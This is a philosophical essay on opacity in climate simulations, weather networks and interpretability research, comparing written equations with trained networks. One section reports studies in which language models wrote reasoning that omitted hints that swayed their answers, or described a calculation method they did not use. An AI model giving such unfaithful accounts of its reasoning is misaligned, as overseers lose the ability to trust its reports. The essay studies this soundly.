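In one way a misnamed parameter is worse than the weights of a network, because nobody mistakes the weight into unit 7 for a measurement of friction. But the name also gives the user something to check. She can hang the physical weight in her laboratory, find no friction, and learn that her simulation is right for the wrong reason. The same kind of check exposed a problem in CM3, a climate model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton that simulated too little warming over the twentieth century. Hourdin and colleagues report that scientists could obtain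 more realistic warming by lowering the size at which cloud droplets turn into rain, but only to sizes smaller than observations support. Because the parameter was supposed to represent a droplet size, they could recognise that the improvement did not justify the change.

### Who is to blame for a wrong result?

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard (Hasse's co-author) and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that the parts of climate models have become so entangled that no one can judge a part by itself. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, reconstructs their argument. The parts of a climate model interact at every step, so the result can't be divided into contributions from the clouds, the ocean and the land. Programmers also add kludges, inelegant fixes that improve the current model, and later parts come to depend on them. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that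 scientists lack "analytic understanding", the ability to say how far each part is responsible for the model's successes and failures, and that evidence can confirm or count against the model only as a whole.

In the spring example, the false friction and the coarse steps are both errors, but they offset each other. Removing only the friction makes the swings grow 145-fold, and refining only the steps makes them nearly die out. Because either change alone ruins the fit, someone who tests the parts one at a time will conclude that both are right.

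O'Loughlin objects that climate scientists do trace errors to parts of their models. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model ran too warm when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified the part that produces clouds, which depends on particles in the air, as the source. Lenhard and Winsberg could ask whether the clouds caused all of the error or only half of it. O'Loughlin replies that this question can always be asked, so if it counted against a diagnosis, it would rule out every diagnosis, and Lenhard and Winsberg would have had no reason to look for evidence in the scientific literature, as they did. They also grant that modellers have tracked down some errors.

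That seems right, but 300 is a lot of runs to need for one answer. The difficulty has also recurred on a larger scale. Several models prepared for the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had sensitivities outside the range scientists expected from earlier models, and *Fixing High-ECS Models* calls it "no easy task" to find out why. Lenhard and Winsberg may have exaggerated a real problem.

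Boge considered their argument when he contrasted simulations with networks. He admits that repeated readjustment can take scientists away from what the parts of a model originally meant, and that a simulation may lose its explanatory value if unrealistic assumptions come to dominate. But he replies that modellers still begin by conceptualising the climate, even if piece by piece, and that afterwards they can, at least in principle, trace how the partial models are connected, replace unrealistic assumptions and use a less distorting method of solution.

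The appeal to the first step is a weak argument by itself. The user of the spring also began by conceptualising a spring, and she ended up with friction that doesn't exist. A good beginning matters only if some of the knowledge survives the tuning, and in her case much of it does. She doesn't know the true strength of the friction, but she knows that the program contains a restoring force proportional to distance and a drag proportional to speed, because no value of $c$ can change the form of the equations. If she pulls the weight out twice as far, the simulated swing will be exactly twice as large, a kind of guarantee that the capped network from earlier lacked.

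She can also carry out Boge's repairs, because she knows what they would fix. Two lines of algebra show that the growth and the false friction cancel. Nobody can do the algebra for a climate model, so the NCAR scientists had to use experiments, but they had a list of candidates that included "clouds".

### Models that agree until it matters

If different settings fit the same observations equally well, the observations haven't determined the model's content. Something else has, perhaps the order in which people tried things. This is common in climate modelling. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012) presents three versions of an earlier Hamburg model with different tuning, all of them plausible. (Their sensitivities differed less than the modellers had anticipated.)

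Past warming leaves a larger gap. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while aerosols, the small particles in polluted air, cool it by an uncertain amount. A model that is too sensitive can therefore still match the record if its aerosols cool too much. Mauritsen and Roeckner use a rough formula for the warming at a given time,

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{|\lambda| + \epsilon\gamma},$$

where $F$ is the total change in heating and $\epsilon\gamma$, which represents heat going into the deep ocean, is 0.96 in their model. The tuned model has $|\lambda| = 1.65$, so it needs $F = 2.61$ watts per square metre to warm by 1 kelvin. To imitate the version with a sensitivity of 7 kelvin, they lower $|\lambda|$ to 0.85, and then 1.81 watts are enough. Stronger aerosol cooling can account for the difference of 0.8. When they ran a slightly fuller version of these equations, they indeed got similar overall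 warming in both cases, with peak aerosol cooling of 0.65 watts in one and about 1.5 in the other.

The two versions diverge in the future, when greenhouse gases will dominate. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 4.1 watts per square metre in the model. By the same formula, that warms the less sensitive version by 1.6 kelvin and the more sensitive one by 2.3, before the deep ocean has fully warmed. The past record gives a clue about which version is more accurate. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, so the more sensitive version came out too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s.

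Networks have the same problem in a more extreme form. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on data from the same source that was held out of training. They trained 50 image-recognition networks in the same way except for the random numbers at the start. Each network classified about 75.9 per cent of standard test images correctly, with a spread of around a tenth of a percentage point, so ordinary testing gives no reason to prefer one to another.

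D'Amour and colleagues then used stress tests, which check how a model behaves on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a relevant way. They tested networks that classify photographs and medical images, process language and predict patients' health from their records. In every application, they found that models with nearly equal test scores could behave differently on the stress tests. For simplified theoretical networks, they could choose a small shift in the inputs that tripled one network's error but hardly affected another network with the same test score.

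However, their first example isn't a network at all. It is a simple epidemic model that people wrote by hand, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data can determine only that difference. Say that the growth rate is 0.1 per day. An infectious period of 10 days with $\beta = 0.2$ fits perfectly, and so does a period of 2 days with $\beta = 0.6$. But the share of people infected at the peak is

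$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is 15 per cent in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which they happened to start.

So handwritten models can also have content that neither the data nor a designer determined, and an arbitrary starting value can settle it. But their users know more about what is undetermined than users of deep networks do. The epidemiologist can say exactly what her data leave open, so she knows what other evidence to look for. Studies of patients can narrow down the infectious period, and surveys of people's contacts can narrow down $\beta$. A climate modeller can name sensitivity and aerosol cooling as the two quantities that compensate for each other. Someone with 50 image networks knows that they differ, but she doesn't know how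 until she thinks of a stress test that reveals the difference.

D'Amour and colleagues describe an in-between case, in which they built 1,000 linear models to predict the pressure inside people's eyes from their genes. Many genetic variants often occur together, so the models could use different variants from the same group and still do about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, and a model's score on the British participants was a poor predictor of its score on the others (the rank correlation was 0.135). The models' parameters came from fitting, but each belongs to a named variant. A geneticist can therefore list the variants that two models weight differently, though she may not know which of them affect the eye.

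### Weather from equations and weather from examples

Weather forecasting allows a closer comparison, because equations and trained networks now do the same job. A few years ago, researchers trained an ensemble of 32 networks on past weather. Beisbart writes in *Digging deeper with deep learning* that they used "almost no scientific knowledge about the weather". The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European physical model, and later networks have done better than such models.

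Pangu-Weather is a network trained on global weather data from 1979 to 2017. It takes in the winds, temperature, humidity and pressure pattern at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus surface conditions, and predicts the same quantities for a later time. Nobody programmed it with the facts that air has inertia and that a disturbance needs time to travel. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) therefore expected that disturbing the atmosphere in one place would change the forecast everywhere at once.

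They tested this on a calm, average atmosphere, smoother than any real day in the training data. Left to itself, the network would have moved away from this average state $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, so they subtracted the drift at every step:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = N(\mathbf{x}_t) - \big(N(\bar{\mathbf{x}}) - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\big) + \mathbf{f}.$$

Here $N$ is the network and $\mathbf{f}$ is any steady push that the experimenters add. If $\mathbf{f}$ is zero and the atmosphere starts in its average state, it stays there, so anything that happens after a disturbance is a response to it.

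First, they heated the air over part of the tropics by a tenth of a degree per day. The effects spread outward from the source, as theory predicts, and by day 20 a chain of waves outside the tropics had shifted the height of a pressure surface by more than 100 metres. Second, they put a dip in the high-level pressure pattern at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. Storms developed downstream over several days. The storms were much weaker in summer conditions, as they should be.

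In the third and perhaps hardest test, Hakim and Masanam lowered one pressure surface by 100 metres in one region and left the air at rest, a state that hardly occurs in nature outside the tropics. Air should first rush towards the low pressure and then, because the Earth rotates, turn until it blows around the low. In the network's forecasts, the wind was still blowing inward after one hour, at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached about 10 metres per second and begun to turn clockwise. After six hours it blew nearly parallel to the pressure contours, and the dip had shrunk from 100 metres to 58. At the equator, where the turning effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

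Finally, Hakim and Masanam added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic. Only those deeper than about 5 hectopascals grew into hurricanes, which fits the common view that a hurricane needs a strong enough initial disturbance. When they removed all the water vapour, a system that had previously intensified fast decayed instead. The network contains no term for the heat that condensing vapour releases, but its forecasts depend on vapour as one would expect from the effect of that heat on real storms.

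Hakim and Masanam conclude that the network has encoded realistic physics. There is good evidence that the network does more than retrieve similar days from the past, but it is mostly qualitative, because they compared the results with theory and earlier studies and did not run the same experiments in a physical model. They also found a flaw that a conventional model wouldn't have, since such a model uses the same equations for every step length. Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and the forecast jumped slightly whenever it switched between them because each had learned a slightly different version of the atmosphere.

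Two later tests went less well for learned models. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave Pangu-Weather starting states that differed by tiny amounts. In physical models such differences grow very fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In Pangu-Weather they did not, which would wrongly imply that forecasts could extend indefinitely. With starting errors as large as those in present-day observations, the network largely agreed with physical models. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet after removing all strong tropical cyclones from its data. Its general forecasts stayed about as accurate, but it could not forecast the strongest storms. When they removed strong storms from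 only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

These results are fairly consistent with one another. The networks have learned regularities that hold across the range of weather in their data. These extend to some unusual situations, such as air at rest beside a dip in pressure, but not to others, and nobody could have predicted which by reading the weights.

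Physical models, like networks, have to be tested for whether they obey physical laws. The errors that the Hamburg group corrected in 2013 affected the conservation of energy, which the modellers had certainly meant to include, and Hourdin and colleagues remark that exact conservation "turns out not to be an easy task". The explicit Euler method also broke the conservation of energy, in a program of two lines. But when a physical model fails such a test, its makers know that the program departs from what they intended, and they can look for the mistake and correct it. If small errors grow too slowly in Pangu-Weather, the program has no such mistake for its makers to correct, because training minimised the error on the training data, as they intended. They can instead retrain it with a different aim or more data.

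### Half written, half learned

Some programs combine the two methods. NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model from Google, solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air and uses a trained network for clouds and other small-scale processes. Climate scientists have also replaced the cloud calculations in otherwise conventional models with trained networks. The network that failed in Kawamleh's example was one of these.

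The idea that a model can contain content no designer chose is older than deep learning. Hasse and Lenhard describe how users of the van der Waals equation replaced the constant $a$ with a function of temperature to improve the fit. The rest of the equation kept its physical derivation, but nobody derived the new function or its parameters from anything.

In such a program, the written and learned parts exchange known quantities. A cloud network receives the temperature and humidity of a column of air and returns rates of heating and moistening. Its users therefore know what its inputs and outputs represent at every step, though they may not know which aspects of the column it relies on. They can also compare those rates, column by column, with the rates from a detailed simulation of clouds, whereas no one can make such a comparison for an intermediate layer of Pangu-Weather. The equations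 around the network still restrict how its output can affect the wind.

Errors can still cross the boundary between the network and the rest of the model. The network's output changes the next state of the air, which becomes the network's next input, so after a thousand steps it may be hard to tell which part caused a wrong forecast. Lenhard and Winsberg's worry applies here at least as strongly as to a conventional climate model. Someone who later tunes the remaining parameters may also hide a fault in the network by adjusting a number that is supposed to represent a physical quantity, as the false friction hid the error of the Euler method.

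Hasse and Lenhard are therefore right that the transition is continuous. It runs from the spring to Pangu-Weather through tuned climate models, equations with 30 fitted parameters, and hybrids. Some simulations do contain content that nobody chose. The interaction energies in lattice models of liquids, for example, have no more physical meaning than a neural network's weights, even though they belong to equations that people wrote.

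A gradual series of cases can connect two different things, so the series here doesn't show that there is only one kind of ignorance. Even the cases at the ends mix two kinds. At one end, users mainly lack the consequences of statements they can read, and at the other they mainly lack the statements. The Hamburg modellers knew that their model included clouds. They didn't know that correcting the clouds would double the warming, but with enough runs they found out why. Tuning therefore doesn't remove the distinction between the two kinds of ignorance. But the distinction applies to the parts of a program, so it doesn't sort whole programs into simulations and networks. In NeuralGCM, the kind of ignorance changes between the equations for the wind and the network.

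## Had science met this kind of opacity before deep learning?

Even if the learned part of a weather model is opaque in a way that the written part isn't, that doesn't necessarily put scientists in a new position. Boge and Grünke took this view in their joint 2019 preprint. They thought that learning methods and simulations are opaque for different reasons, but they found a similar, older case for each kind of opacity they had identified.

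Their precedent for opacity due to complexity is social. In the late 1940s the physicist Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams for calculating how particles interact, without deriving them rigorously from quantum field theory. Freeman Dyson supplied the proofs, and Feynman admitted privately that he had never thoroughly understood them. He accepted a mathematical result whose justification was opaque to him, much as the user of a simulation does.

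Critics replied that Feynman could at least have asked Dyson. The philosophers Kaminski and Schneider point to simulated crash tests, in which the buckling of a thin metal tube depends heavily on tiny differences in the material and even on settings of the solution method. They say nobody understands those equations from the inside. In the thesis *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, which contains a revised version of the joint paper, Grünke (2022) answers that engineers already have some insight into the program if they know which settings affect the result and can test how much. This is a fair answer about simulations, but it doesn't refute the critics' point about experts.

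Boge and Grünke find a precedent for the opacity of learning methods in measuring instruments. Physicists at ATLAS, for example, had to work out the exact material of a new detector layer from particle data, even though people had built it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) supports them on one point, which is that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how a network learns. But the paper attributes part of this opacity to complexity, which makes it harder to treat method and complexity as separate sources of opacity.

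Boge and Grünke's main case concerns a third kind of opacity, which they call model-opacity. A network may succeed because of some mechanism in the world that produced the data, and its users may not know that mechanism.

### A formula for hydrogen

In the 1880s nobody knew why hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johann Jakob Balmer* (2008), early investigators thought of atoms as something like musical instruments and looked for simple harmonic ratios between the lines, until Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that this approach was inadequate.

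Balmer, a teacher at a girls' school in Basel, started from precise measurements of four lines. He looked for a common factor and found that the wavelengths were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of 364.56 nanometres. These fractions look irregular. But if one writes the second as 16/12 and the fourth as 36/32, the numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is smaller by 4. So for $m = 3, 4, 5, 6$,

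$$\lambda = h\,\frac{m^2}{m^2-4}, \qquad h = 364.56\ \text{nm}.$$

For the red line, $m = 3$, the formula gives $\tfrac{9}{5} \times 364.56 = 656.208$ nanometres. The measured value was 656.210. The largest of the four errors was about one part in 40,000.

Balmer also calculated a fifth line, at 396.965 nanometres, without knowing it existed. A colleague told him that astronomers and spectroscopists had already measured it, along with several others in the ultraviolet, and the formula fitted those too. So he had successfully predicted a line without being able to explain it. Physicists were bewildered about what could produce lines so unlike the harmonics they expected.

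Niels Bohr explained Balmer's formula in 1913 by proposing that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, proportional to $-1/n^2$ for whole numbers $n$. The atom emits light when the electron drops from a higher level to a lower one, and the energy lost determines the light's wavelength. All of Balmer's lines come from drops to the second level, and the 4 in his formula is the square of that level's number, 2. Balmer had died in 1898, according to the Linda Hall Library.

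Boge and Grünke compare a network that detects an unexpected signal in collider data with Balmer's discovery. In both cases, scientists have a pattern that works but no model of what lies behind it. More computing power would not have helped the physicists of 1885, who needed new concepts. Boge and Grünke conclude that model-opacity is a general problem of exploratory science and is not specific to machine learning.

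### How far does the analogy hold?

Physicists could read Balmer's formula. They could see that a line's wavelength depended only on its place in the series, and that the lines would crowd together towards 364.56 nanometres without ever passing it. They could also rearrange it. Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{4}{h}\left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{m^2}\right),$$

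which is Rydberg's formula with $R = 4/h$ and the lower number set to 2. Written this way, each line is a difference between two similar terms, and Bohr could interpret those terms as energies.

The rearrangement also exposes a mistake Balmer made. He suspected that there were more series, and he generalised his formula by replacing the 4 with $n^2$ while keeping $h$ fixed. For $n = 3$ and $m = 4$, that gives 833 nanometres. Rydberg's version gives 1,875, the line's actual wavelength. The two generalisations agree on every line Balmer could check but differ by more than a factor of two on the next series. Trained networks can also agree on all the available data and differ elsewhere, but anyone can find exactly where these two formulas differ.

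A network trained to turn the numbers 3 to 6 into the four wavelengths would give its users none of this directly. They could enter 7, but they would have no reason to trust the answer, and they would find no recognizable squared term in the network's weights.

Balmer's formula was readable in 1885 because it was short and its form was familiar, even though its symbols had very little meaning at the time. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses Humphreys's later idea of "representational opacity", which is partly about machine-constructed features that may mean nothing to scientists in the field. The paper contrasts these with *local* representation, where most elements of a model each stand for an element of the phenomenon. Balmer's formula wasn't local in this sense when he published it. He called $h$ the "fundamental number of hydrogen"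 but couldn't connect it with anything in the atom, and $m$ was just a whole number.

This difference doesn't affect what Boge and Grünke use the analogy for. They need a case in which people had a successful pattern but no mechanism, and Balmer's is a very good one because physicists could read every symbol in his formula and still couldn't explain why it worked. But the case isn't a precedent for what-opacity, because physicists knew which features the formula used.

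The two kinds of ignorance can occur separately:

| Case | Do users know which features the prediction depends on? | Do they know the mechanism behind the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Two weights fitted to a spring | Yes | Yes |
| Balmer's formula in 1885 | Yes | No |
| Network for the heavy Higgs boson, on simulated collisions | Only in part | Yes, because physicists wrote the simulation |
| Network that finds an unexpected signal in new collider data | No | No |

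Boge and Grünke come close to this distinction when they discuss what a classifier learns. A network trained on simulated collisions approximates a ratio of likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability of some data given a hypothesis. The physicists know the hypothesis because they built it into the simulation. If the same sort of network flags something unforeseen in real data, its output corresponds at best to "a likelihood conditioned on an unknown hypothesis".

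In medicine both gaps can occur together. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* discusses a DeepMind network that warns of declining kidney function. The network is too large for people to work out how it turns a patient's record into a warning. The paper adds that even a minimal model can be opaque if no theory or evidence connects it to what it predicts. Older warning systems rely on markers that doctors have causal reasons to watch, such as creatinine in the blood, whereas the network relies on regularities among a vast number of variables. Compressing it into a formula as short as Balmer's would close the first gap, but the second might remain.

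In 2022 Boge warned against confusing the task of establishing what a trained network represents with the later task of connecting that to an underlying mechanism. He agrees with the Balmer argument that ignorance of the mechanism is nothing new, so he looks elsewhere for what is new about deep learning's opacity.

### Explanations that nobody has thought of

Boge and Grünke connect model-opacity with a broader worry about science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes contrastive underdetermination, the possibility that the evidence for one theory supports other theories equally well. In its simplest example, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but doesn't show how many of each she bought.

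In that example we can at least list the possibilities, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists often can't list theirs. They tend to choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. If the shop also sells pears and nobody has thought of pears, checking every combination of apples and oranges will lead to a wrong answer, however carefully it's done. Stanford's evidence is that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted and that the evidence of the time would have supported just as well. He infers that scientists today have probably missed serious alternatives to their theories too.

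Planing has the same limitation. When Chang and colleagues removed the mass from their data and the network failed, they narrowed the possible explanations within quantum field theory, the framework in which particle physicists work. The procedure didn't give them a model. If the right model lies outside that framework, more planing won't lead to it, just as testing more vibrating mechanisms wouldn't have led the physicists of the 1880s to Bohr's atom.

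This is why Boge and Grünke suspect that even Laplace's demon might not escape model-opacity. The demon can repeat every step of training because someone wrote down the rules for those steps. Boge and Grünke see no comparable rules that lead from a network's output to the mechanism behind the data, and they find it unclear whether anyone could go through all possible hypotheses systematically. They call this speculation and give no final verdict. In a footnote, they mention Stanford's "cognitive supercreatures", who could conceive of every possible explanation and for whom model-opacity would disappear, but reply that we have no evidence of a method such creatures could use.

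The outcome depends heavily on which demon we imagine. Laplace's original knew all the forces of nature, so it would have known the mechanism from the start. Boge and Grünke use a more modest demon that knows the algorithm and its inputs and calculates vastly faster than people do. Even that demon could search systematically by listing every formula or program in order of length and keeping the ones that fit the data. If a program can express the mechanism, the demon will eventually reach it.

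The demon would also keep countless other hypotheses that fit equally well, and would still have to choose among them and work out which symbols stand for things in the world. Balmer's and Rydberg's general formulas would both stay on its list until someone measured a line in the infrared. The difficulty of choosing and interpreting hypotheses is therefore a better reason to think the demon might fail than the difficulty of listing them.

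Critics of Stanford's argument object that individual scientists may miss an alternative that the scientific community as a whole would find. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff rejects two replies to this objection. He also argues that Stanford gives no evidence that unconceived alternatives are likely for the theories scientists accept now or will accept in future. If he is right, model-opacity may usually be temporary, as it was for hydrogen, but that would not make it any more specific to machine learning.

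Model-opacity may also be misnamed. Humphreys defined opacity as ignorance about a *process*, such as running a program, but here the unknown mechanism is in the things being modeled, such as hydrogen atoms or colliding protons. Kaminski raised this objection with Boge and Grünke, and in the version in Grünke's thesis, Grünke concedes "a partial shift in focus".

### From "not unique" to "unique" and back?

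Boge has taken a position three times on whether the opacity of machine learning is new, and the positions seem at first to conflict. In 2019 he and Grünke denied that machine learning brings any unique opacity, and in 2022 he argued that what-opacity is unique to it. In his article for the 2025 volume of the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*, a German yearbook for the philosophy of technology, he endorses both papers within a few paragraphs. He writes that there "seems to be" a new dimension of opacity unique to AI, but also that AI adds nothing to the depth of opacity and that inherently opaque methods are nothing new.

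In the 2025 article, Boge holds that AI brings nothing new in the depth of opacity, meaning whether a particular person, all humans or every possible agent is ignorant. He also finds nothing new in its source, which may be complexity or the method itself. He does think AI changes what people are ignorant of. These claims are consistent because they answer different questions.

The 2019 paper is harder to fit in. It already distinguishes *how* a machine learns from *what* it learns, and illustrates the difference with two experiments that Boge used again in 2022. But its discussion of the "what" moves within a few pages from the features a network uses to the physics behind those features, and it names only the second. The paper then denies that any of the opacities is unique, but it shows this only for the missing mechanism and doesn't discuss the missing features separately.

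In the revised version in Grünke's thesis, which he defended in October 2022, model-opacity is now only "presumably" not unique. According to a footnote, Boge has since developed a finer-grained view that "may allow for a specialty in ML after all". A new passage adds that networks exploit information in the data that researchers may not have, so they can predict new phenomena while leaving it unclear how to explain them. So Boge did change his mind, because he noticed a question that the joint paper had not addressed. He had to drop that paper's claim to have covered every case, but could keep almost everything else in it.

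In his 2025 article, Boge grants that AI is opaque in a particular way because people delegate the learning of new facts to a machine, but he replies that opaque methods are familiar from measurement. This reply leaves a gap, because a physicist who doesn't know exactly how a detector works usually knows which quantity it is supposed to measure. Measurement is therefore a better precedent for not knowing how a device works than for not knowing what it has found.

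### Asking what guided the discovery

Boge and Grünke concede one difference: scientists can ask a human colleague, but not a machine, for the physical intuitions behind a discovery. Science as a whole may therefore become more opaque if machines make more and more discoveries.

Balmer described looking for a common factor, rewriting two fractions and noticing the squares. To explain how he got from one step to the next, he wrote only that he "gradually arrived" at the formula. The writer at Crooked Timber remarks that our knowledge of each other's minds is often opaque, and that our knowledge of our own sometimes is too. People's accounts of their own reasoning can also be wrong. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its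 position when asked for their reasons.

Since 2019, one class of networks, language models, has become able to answer such questions. These models readily generate explanations of how they reached a result, and researchers have begun to check whether the explanations are true.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add separately.

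Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to what-opacity in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. A user relying on the written reasoning to find out which part of the input had mattered would usually have missed the hint.

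Other results are more encouraging. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to choose between things like flats or loans according to randomly generated weights for attributes such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The training showed the models example choices but not the weights. When asked how much each attribute counted, the models answered fairly accurately, and further training on such questions made them more accurate, including about other decisions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time.

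So these models had some access to what drove their answers, but it was patchy, and they could produce a fluent explanation even when it failed. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the percentages may not hold for the newer ones. In each experiment, the researchers could recognise a false account only because they had planted the hint, preference or concept themselves or had traced the computation, and nobody has that advantage with a real discovery.

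A scientist can still use a doubtful account as a suggestion. If a language model's account of itself is that it relied on a certain ratio, for example, the scientist can plane that ratio away. Similarly, when a language model suggests a mechanism, physicists can test it as they would a colleague's, without knowing where it came from.

Most of the networks in this debate, however, produce no language. AlphaFold2 outputs the positions of atoms, and the network for the heavy Higgs boson outputs a single number. A biologist can ask a language model why AlphaFold2 predicted a certain fold, but the answer will be a guess unless the language model has a way to examine AlphaFold2.

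## Can the learned model be recovered from a trained network?

Anyone who has a network's weights can examine them directly, without relying on a verbal account. Interpretability researchers do this to try to find out what a trained network has learned and how it uses what it learned. If they succeeded completely, the network's users would know which features of the data it relies on, and its what-opacity would be gone. The clearest successes so far involve small networks that perform simple tasks.

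### Addition on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Current language models are transformers, whose distinctive part, attention, mixes information from several inputs in proportions that the network calculates from those inputs. This transformer had one layer, 512 hidden units and more than 220,000 parameters. It received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

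The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, evidently because it had memorised the training pairs. It began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, and then its accuracy on them rose quite suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Anyone could check the network's outputs by doing the addition, but nobody knew how the network arrived at them.

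It turned out to treat numbers as positions on a dial. An ordinary clock face, which adds modulo 12, is enough to show the method. Each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 8 sits at 240° and 7 at 210°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(240°+210°) = \cos 240°\cos 210° - \sin 240°\sin 210° = 0.433 - 0.433 = 0,$$

$$\sin(240°+210°) = \sin 240°\cos 210° + \cos 240°\sin 210° = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.$$

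The direction with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is correct because 8 + 7 is 3 modulo 12. The method needs no step for subtracting 12, because going past the top of the dial has the same effect.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate $c$ a score,

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. The whole number $k$ sets how far round the dial each step of 1 goes. With a single dial, some wrong answer always scores almost as well as the right one. For $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore used five dials, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer gets about 1.4 and the right one gets 5.

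Nanda and colleagues tested this description by examining the network's weights and then deleting parts of its output and hidden activity. The weights from the hidden units to the output consisted of waves at the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent. Deleting any one of those frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. The network did worse than guessing when the researchers removed the ten directions in the hidden layer's activity that carry the five cosines and five sines. The deletions are the strongest evidence, because a pattern can be present in a network's weights without contributing to its output.

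Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could also look for them earlier in training. The dials had been forming gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while the score on new pairs was still poor. The score improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. So finding out what this network had learned helped to explain how it had learned it. Boge had allowed for the reverse, that knowing how a network learned could help to show what it had learned.

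Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number were harder to interpret. Earlier studies found that they seemed to need every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from the researchers' choice of mathematical tool, which suited addition but not multiplication. With a tool that looks at exponents, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network can be seen to convert multiplication into addition. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 4 is the fourth power of 3 and 5 is the fifth, their product is the ninth power. This equals the third power, which is 6, because the sequence repeats every six steps. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 is 6 modulo 7.

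### A second way to add

Two networks can learn the same task from the same examples and still calculate differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. In another network, they fixed the attention so that it always mixed the inputs in the same proportions. This network also arranged the numbers in circles and learned to add perfectly, but it used the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

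On a clock face, 8 and 7 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which resembles finding the right slice of a pizza. It can do this without multiplying one input by the other. It does need absolute values, which the hidden units can compute because $|z| = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$.

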